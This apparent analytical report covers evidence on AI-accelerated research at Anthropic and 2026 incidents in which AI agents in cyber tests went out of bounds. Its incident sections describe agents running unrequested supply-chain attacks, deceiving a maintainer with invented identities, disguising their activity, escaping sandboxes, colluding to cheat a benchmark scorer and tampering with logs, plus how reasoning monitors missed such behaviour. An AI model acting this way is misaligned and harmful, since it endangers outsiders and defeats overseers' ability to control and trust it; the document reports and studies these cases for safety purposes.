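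The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's progress on the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the rate of progress has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

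The interval covers only part of the uncertainty. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals, which would fit the lower figure. OpenAI's data also show a much smaller change. According to the Russian article, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index. That is about 17% more than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although Epoch used a different version of the index.

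METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can hire more people and run more experiments without speeding up the growth of its training compute. But if such inputs explain much of the acceleration, AI's share is probably below 80%.

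Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. METR (2026) had already objected in May to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

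Even if the surveyed employees were right about their own work, the company wouldn't improve its models 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 12-fold the steps that take half of the development time, and leaves the rest, such as waiting for experiments, unchanged. The whole process then takes 54% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's finding is close to Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a twofold speedup from AI. Whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on how much of the extra pace comes from AI. If the share is 80%, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6. But the interval around 1.9 easily leaves room for a full doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed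 an early warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying they protect commercially sensitive information and avoid giving competitors a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He also said many of METR's conclusions match his own. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, which is one reason to trust its reading of the hidden evidence. The published index is still a weak guide to research as a whole, since it measures tasks that are easy to check.

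### Why company records and benchmarks differ

Naam argues that time horizons based on benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work. He compares the task lengths at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He estimates this length at 16 minutes for work at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for vague or impossible requests and broken tools, and at nine minutes for work at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

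The nine- and six-hour figures are extrapolations. According to Naam, the longest 80% horizon METR has measured is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. For later models, he uses a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index. The rule describes models METR has tested and may not hold for stronger ones. Using METR's four hours instead shrinks the gaps to 15-fold and 27-fold. These figures probably understate the gaps somewhat, because the models in use by October were more capable than Mythos Preview.

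METR's explanation is that a company's staff know their code, while the people METR times are newcomers. In its small test, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If an OpenAI researcher would need 16 minutes, a newcomer might take between 80 minutes and nearly five hours, and the upper end of that range exceeds the horizon METR measured for Mythos Preview. Naam assumes that newcomers take at most ten times as long as experts, so he concludes that this difference can't explain a gap of 33 or 41. He is right that some gap remains with the extrapolated values, between twofold and eightfold. But the explanation accounts for far more of the gap than he allows if OpenAI's estimates describe an expert's time. OpenAI refers only to the time "a human" would take, and if the classifier estimated an ordinary programmer's time, most of the gap would remain unexplained.

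Real requests are also vaguer than test tasks. If a researcher asks an agent for something impossible, its failure doesn't measure its ability, and Naam has tried to correct for such cases. But the agents' own limits cause part of the difficulty with vague work. In the shadow evaluations, agents abandoned good ideas too soon even though the research questions were clear. Benchmarks with automatic scoring mostly don't test this kind of judgement, so their time horizons overstate what agents can do in jobs that require it.

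The two sides also count success differently, and an 80% standard magnifies the effect. METR repairs or removes broken tasks, while in a company some jobs fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If one task in ten failed regardless of length, the invented agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6 would see its 50% horizon drop only from 60 minutes to 46, but its 80% horizon would drop from 12 minutes to about five. If one task in five failed this way, the agent would have no 80% horizon, because its success rate would fall just short of 80% on even the shortest tasks.

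At 50% success the gap looks smaller. Drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two October figures, with each placed at the middle of its time range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. Naam quotes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, the gap is 14- to 18-fold, and the difference between METR's contractors and maintainers could explain all of it.

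Naam's other claim is that the gap keeps growing, because real horizons rise much more slowly than benchmarks predict. The same rough fit can be applied to OpenAI's figures for March:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The bottom row supports Naam, who bases his argument on 80% success. The top row doesn't, since a doubling every five months is close to the 4.7 months that AISI found for hacking tasks, though slower than the latest reported rate for METR's tasks. The 50% figures are also the more solid ones. The 80% horizons lie far below the two-hour tasks from which the curve starts, and rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could put the October value anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes. (Its match with Naam's adjusted figure is partly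 luck.)

The two rows suggest that agents can now sometimes finish much longer jobs but haven't become much more dependable on short ones. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on METR's tasks, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's records.

The sources agree more closely that agents are improving than on how capable they are. METR's developers went from being slowed down by AI to probably being sped up by it, OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success on tasks of two to four hours, and Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025. But agents with a benchmark horizon of about a work week still fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A constant bias in OpenAI's time estimates or METR's choice of tasks would hardly affect the trend, but it would fully affect any comparison between the two sets of figures.

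An experiment could separate most of the causes. OpenAI could sample the tasks its researchers delegate, pay both its own staff and outside contractors to do them, and time how long each group takes. The ratio of their times would show how much of the gap comes from knowing the code. If staff then graded the agents' results without seeing the classifier's grades, the remaining gap would show how much depends on the definition of success.

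## Agents that acted outside the test

In several hacking tests in 2026, agents attacked real computers or tried to deceive real people, although no one had asked them to. We can study these incidents in detail, but they don't show how common such behavior is. To learn from each one, we need to know what separated the agents from the outside world and how that separation failed.

### The British institute's July test

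Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare an existing range with a new one. According to AISI's incident report, 43 of the 122 runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use, and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in virtual machines that kept them away from the institute's other systems. But AISI gave them access to the open internet so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

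In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that other people would install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

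Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions meant to mislead other AI systems. One agent left accounts and a public offer of collaboration for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

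Nobody had been watching the agents as they worked, and the institute noticed only on the fourth day, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because other agents acted outside the test even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The instructions also didn't forbid deceiving outsiders. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need that instruction.

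In July, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs (21%, 95% Wilson interval 11% to 35%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%, interval 0.5% to 15%). These intervals are too narrow because they assume independent runs, and some agents reused what earlier agents had left behind. These runs alone are modest evidence that the two models differ.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's hacking tests that month were meant to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how its models got around the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Several models with reduced safeguards took part, but the main one was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Standard reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over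 several days.

An outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, suggests that the agents were trying to understand and fool the scorer of ExploitGym, the benchmark they were working on. Fortune (2026) had reported a different motive in July, saying that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days working to get the scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

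If the agents had been looking only for the answers, OpenAI could have given them less reason to explore by keeping solutions off any system they might reach. But agents trying to find out how the scorer will treat a cheat still have a reason to explore after the solutions are removed.

OpenAI asked for the independent investigation and restricted it to 7–13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators therefore studied the attack but not the earlier weeks in which the behaviour developed. OpenAI itself traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

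OpenAI was also slow to realise that its own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes plans for tighter network limits, regular security testing, monitoring of the models' reasoning, and changes to training. It also claims that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI ran its most capable model on its riskiest tasks with less oversight than it applies to its products.

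### The tests with an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records of 141,006 runs and found three incidents spread over six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). All three involved capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

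In one challenge, the invented target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another challenge, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

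In Irregular's tests of OpenAI models, an invented name also matched a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the problem affected a few of its customers and calls for common standards on internet access during tests.

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in a longer assessment in September, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

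The new evidence came mostly from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from some point in a transcript, change what it sees, and check whether it acts differently. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked unless the proof was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop was partly chance, because it continued the attack in most of its replays. This weakens the July account's most encouraging observation, that the newest model had recognised a real target and stopped without prompting.

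The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, which gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question.

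### Permitted, misconfigured and defeated boundaries

The three groups of cases need different remedies:

| Boundary | Tests | How the agents got online | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted access | AISI's cyber ranges | AISI had switched the internet on | Limits on which sites agents can reach and what they can do there |
| Misconfigured isolation | Irregular's challenges | The testers wrongly thought the connection was closed | A check from inside the sandbox before the first run |
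| Deliberate circumvention | OpenAI's internal tests | Agents exploited flaws in shared infrastructure | Stronger barriers, and monitoring that can stop a run |

Only OpenAI's agents showed that they could defeat a barrier. The AISI and Irregular cases are evidence about what agents tend to do, and I think AISI's is clearer. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, but that hardly amounts to permission to invent people and deceive a stranger. The prompt in Irregular's tests contained a false statement, so the testers are partly to blame for the models' confusion, though the resampling results show that confusion doesn't excuse everything Mythos 5 did.

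A setup error and an alignment failure can also occur together. Either isolation or a model that checked whether it was allowed to attack would have prevented every attack in Irregular's tests.

### What the institute changed

AISI announced three changes in August. First, it now requires testers to justify internet access and is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. Second, it is introducing live monitoring that can flag or block an action. Third, it is redesigning its evaluations on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, with extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI gave an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It has also reviewed its old records and scanned around 40,000 transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

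Live monitoring probably addresses the largest weakness, since the July activity went on for up to three days before the alert. But a monitor that relies on the model's reasoning can fail when that reasoning is distorted. When Anthropic tried its new reasoning monitors on the old incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's text led them to treat the environment as simulated. A separate monitor that blocks actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably.

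The simplest precaution is to switch off the internet, and according to Mathur, AISI did this for the Zero Energy tests. But this makes the test less like a real attack. A human attacker who meets an unfamiliar program can read its manual, look up recently reported flaws and download a suitable tool. An offline agent has only what it learned in training and what the testers installed, so it may fail because it lacks a tool that any attacker could quickly get. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts object to sealed tests for this reason.

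Testers can put copies of common tools and manuals inside the sandbox, but they have to guess what an inventive agent will want. They can also allow connections to a short list of sites, though this is less safe if a listed site lets visitors post as well as download. An offline test also can't show whether an agent would leave real outsiders alone if it could reach them. AISI built an imitation of the outside world to test this.

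### A rate from a simulation

The new test starts from the kind of situation that led to the July incident. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model gets a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task. It then works in a sandbox with no real internet, where it can attack simulated outside targets that aren't part of its assignment. AISI again switched off the filters against hacking and counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

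Testers can measure these rates in the simulation because every model starts from the same point and they can count the runs in which nothing happened. A case report can't provide such rates, because nobody chose or repeated its conditions. The precision of the rates depends on the number of runs. If both models had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. The 95% intervals would then be 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain.

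Testers can also change one condition at a time. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so clearer instructions are useful but not sufficient. Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

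AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that suspects its targets are fake may attack them more freely than it would real ones, making the measured rate too high. It may also behave better because it suspects a test, making the rate too low.

Replays of the original incident reduce this problem somewhat because they start from real transcripts. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to that point and repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When researchers asked, the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead with it. In Anthropic's separate replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and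 13% of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This comparison is much better evidence of a difference between models than the counts from July.

### Why the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary use

Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of the replays but went out of bounds in only 21% of its original runs. The two figures are compatible because the replays begin at a point where the agent has already failed and is close to attacking. The chance of an attack in a whole run is the chance of reaching such a point multiplied by the chance of attacking from there. If one agent job in 10,000 reached a comparable point and the model then attacked 29.2% of the time, there would be about one attack in 34,000 jobs, before subtracting any that safeguards block. The one-in-10,000 rate is hypothetical, and the true rate can't be determined from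 the incidents or the simulation.

Anthropic's search doesn't establish the rate either. It found seven such runs out of 481 million, but the transcripts came from Anthropic's own research, training and testing, and many of the runs gave the model no internet connection and no reason to attack anything. The rate must be far higher among runs with an open connection and a very hard hacking task.

One well-documented incident is enough to show that a model may deceive a stranger to finish a task. Estimating how often this happens in ordinary use would require records of all jobs, including those where nothing went wrong, and a monitor whose rate of missed cases is known. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst. A log of incidents alone would not include the number of comparable jobs in which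 the agent met the same obstacle and stayed within its limits.
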